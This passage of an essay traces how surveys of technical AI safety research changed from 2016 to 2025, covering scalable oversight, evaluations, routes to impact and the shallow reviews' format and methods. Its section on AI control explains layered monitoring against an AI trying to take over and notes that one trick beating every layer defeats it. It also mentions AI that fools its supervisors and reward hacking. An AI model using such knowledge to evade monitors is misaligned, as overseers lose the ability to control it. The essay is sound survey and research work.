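| 2025 | *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* | No single name | Five headings under "Make AI solve it" | Weaker overseers must supervise stronger systems |

The same problem can have two names even within one document. In their table, Larsen and Lifland list OpenAI's problem as scalable oversight, but in their entry on OpenAI they call it "the informed oversight problem", which was MIRI's name for it.

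The problem changed more than its name did. In 2016 the cleaning robot's owner could judge its work accurately by spending a few hours on it. By 2020 researchers were mostly discussing tasks that people couldn't judge however long they looked. An experiment that hides the reward on 90% of episodes tests the 2016 problem, because the true reward exists and the researchers can look it up. Success in that experiment is only weak evidence that a method would work for supervising a system that knows more than its overseer.

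Scalable oversight became more important to the AI companies. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes it as roughly the companies' best guess at a plan, because human raters won't be able to judge superhuman models reliably.

In 2025 the five headings were weak-to-strong generalisation, AI supervision of AI that improves itself, AI explanations of AI, debate, and training models to explain themselves. Together they contained 25 papers and posts. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) includes a paper called "Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight", so researchers were still using the old name after the reviewers had dropped it as a heading.

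The stated purpose of weak-to-strong work also expanded. In the 2024 review, it was to find better ways to supervise stronger models, then track whether those methods fail as models improve. The 2025 version adds a final step of keeping the stronger systems aligned. That step is what reduces the risk, but it is also the hardest to support with experiments on current models.

### Side effects and evaluations

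Research on side effects went from prominent to nearly absent. *Concrete Problems* listed it as one of its five problems, MIRI's machine-learning agenda included it as impact measures, and Shah covered it in both his review and his talk. By November 2023, the appendices to the first shallow review listed it among dead ideas, and the 2025 review has no heading for it.

The surveys don't explain why it faded. Hendrycks and colleagues had given it the lowest tractability score in 2021, so researchers may have found it too hard. Limits on what agents can access may also have partly replaced it.

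By contrast, work on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, grew. Hendrycks and colleagues listed the detection of hidden abilities as a problem in 2021, and in 2022 Beth Barnes's tests took up part of one of 24 entries. The first shallow review estimated 13 full-time staff at ARC and about 50 elsewhere, and the 2024 edition estimated more than 100. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) has a top-level *Evals* section, with 183 papers and posts under twelve headings, out of about 800 links in the whole review. That overstates the growth a little, because 57 of the 183 are about attacks on models, which earlier editions listed separately.

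The stated reason for doing evaluations also changed. In 2023, the reviewers wrote that evaluations would inform developers, who would "hopefully" extrapolate "and eventually panic". In 2024, they added regulators to the audience and removed the mention of panic. They also called evaluations "arguably not itself safety work but a useful input", and wrote that evaluations addressed none of the standard alignment problems. I think this is right, since an evaluation only helps if somebody acts on the result.

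### Six kinds of route

Most of the routes in these surveys belong to one of six kinds, though a single project can follow several.

One route is to build the missing theory, as MIRI's agent foundations work and Wentworth's selection theorems try to do. This route depends most on the theory being ready in time and applying to the systems people build. In the 2025 review's account, agent foundations researchers first try to understand agents, then prove what is impossible, and "eventually" design safe systems, though a developer would still have to choose one of those designs.

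One route to impact, described in *Concrete Problems*, is to solve problems that recur in stronger systems. This works only if methods carry over from weak systems to strong ones. Redwood Research, for instance, tried to train a language model to write stories in which nobody got hurt, as practice for making AI extremely reliable. Larsen worried that even a failure rate of one in a trillion might not last when a powerful system had reasons to seek power and met very different conditions. He similarly worried that contestants in a contest to detect backdoors in networks, because they want to win, might use tricks that only work on current models.

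One route to impact is to **lower the alignment tax**, the extra cost of making a system aligned. Christiano's work is the clearest example. This route assumes that cost is what stops developers from choosing aligned systems. The consultancy AE Studio goes further and looks for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that make a system both safer and more capable. Developers would need no persuading to use these. But the gain in capabilities would count against such methods on Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire, so the two surveys' standards conflict.

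*ARCHES* and Critch's later post argue for **managing risks from many parties**. This route relies most on the assumption that existing institutions can't cope without new technical work, which Shah and Christiano doubted. The research has grown anyway. Only a couple of the 24 entries in 2022 were mainly about such risks, but the 2025 review added a section called "Multi-agent first", with 62 papers and posts under six headings.

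One route was to use AI to do alignment research, which OpenAI and Conjecture both planned to do in 2022. This works only if AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes too dangerous to use, and if people can tell good research from bad.

**Enlarging the field** is the aim of the Center for AI Safety's courses and contests, and of surveys written for newcomers. The assumption is that extra people will find work that helps. This route can't be judged on its own, because a larger field won't help if the other five routes all fail.

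Evaluations and AI control don't fit well under any of these headings. AI control is research on how to get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm. One part of it wraps the model in several layers of monitoring. The first shallow review explains that an AI that wants to take over has to get past every layer. If five independent layers each miss 40% of attempts (an invented figure), only 0.4⁵, or about 1%, get past all of them. Multiplying probabilities lowered the researchers' chance of success in Barnes's chain of four steps, but here it lowers the AI's. This assumes that the layers fail independently. If the same trick beats every layer, 40% of attempts still succeed.

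In 2023, the reviewers thought the field's actual plan was to combine about a dozen partial methods of this sort and hope that together they would work. No early survey describes that plan, because each project had its own rationale and nobody had proposed the plan as a whole.

### The form that the shallow reviews adopted

From November 2023 the shallow reviews gave nearly every research agenda the same set of fields:

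- a one-sentence summary
- a theory of change
- some of the people involved
- an estimate of full-time staff
- some outputs from that year
- critiques by other people
- funders and an estimate of resources

Each entry in the first edition also had a line for five criteria from Eliezer Yudkowsky, including security and commitment to the common good. The reviewers put a question mark on that line in every entry to remind readers how little groups in the field know about each other. In 2024 they replaced it with tags for the standard problems an agenda might help with, its broad approach, and how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. The 2025 edition still names funders but no longer totals public funding.

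Most of the shallow reviews' original fields had appeared in surveys before 2023, but no single survey had them all. Larks covered outputs and money. Larsen and Lifland gave names and staff numbers, but only five of their entries had a labelled motivation. The early surveys mostly offered the surveyor's own criticisms, while the shallow reviews link to other people's. The early surveys also had no standard place for the route to impact, where a reader could notice that it was missing or weak.

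Some of the entries are very weak, and the fixed form makes these easy to find. One theory of change from 2023 reads, in full, "formalisms will be useful in the future." In 2024, the theory of change for a group studying how networks learn ended with someone else using the work for safety. A game theory group sent in its own critique, saying that its theory of change was "not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI".

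The form can also make it unclear whose claims these are. In 2023 the reviewers marked the assumptions they had supplied for ordinary training on models' outputs as "imputed", and in 2024 they marked the whole theory of change that way. In 2025 Arb Research called nearly the same text the "general theory of change" and put it in quotation marks, so a new reader could easily think that the companies had stated it.

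The tags for standard problems are guesses too, but they show where the agendas cluster. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts 29 agendas for goals that generalise badly, 26 for AI that fools its supervisors and 24 for values that are hard to specify. Only three address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first. The review leaves out policy, which explains part of the gap. But most of the six routes depend on developers adopting the results, and very little of the technical work addresses adoption.

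### How the reviewers made the 2025 edition

The 2025 methodology covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The team collected papers whose title or abstract mentioned AI alignment, AI safety or "steerability", a term some academics prefer. They added everything by about 120 safety researchers, all posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong posts about AI, and links from newsletters, conferences and Twitter.

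Language models filtered more than 3,000 candidate links and suggested where each belonged, but they systematically missed things, so people went through the links again by hand. The team also tried letting AI build the categories from the papers and found the results poor, so they revised the previous year's list instead and divided about 70 agendas among themselves. Ten friends read the draft of about 80 pages, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

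That is much more systematic than anything before 2023, but it didn't catch everything. A reader found an invented critique with a placeholder link in the AE Studio entry, which also had the invented paper titles. The reviewers had looked for critiques through citations and forum links, and warned that their coverage of them was probably very incomplete.

The final list had about 800 links, compared with roughly 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers attribute the increase both to searching harder and to a larger field, which they think is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would become only 360, so most of the increase probably came from searching harder.

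### Were the older surveys too out of date?

In 2023 the reviewers called existing maps of the field "mostly too old to guide you", and wrote that the active agendas had changed completely in five years. They were largely right for their purpose, which was to help people decide where to put money and effort. Larks had stopped after 2021, and Redwood, Conjecture and Ought all changed course within about a year of Larsen and Lifland's last update, so a donor who relied on the 2022 table would have been wrong about all three.

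"Completely" is an overstatement, because the same review lists reward learning at CHAI and mild optimisation, a topic from MIRI's 2016 agenda. Its summary of Elicit's purpose also matches Larsen and Lifland's sentence about Ought almost word for word, and the 2024 edition repeats that summary. The reviewers evidently still found part of an older survey usable, even though they weren't sure what had happened to the organisation.

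Staff numbers and project lists go out of date within about a year. Arguments last longer because readers can still check whether a method would carry over to stronger systems, or whether developers would pay for it. *Concrete Problems*, which did not try to list who was working on what, still explains reward hacking well. Readers can also update some older advice, such as Larsen's verdict on infra-Bayesianism, which depended on his forecast for AGI.

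The shallow reviews will become outdated in the same way. The 2025 team replaced the main division, between understanding and controlling models, with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. They wrote that these categories were specific to that year, and were considering a continuously updated version.
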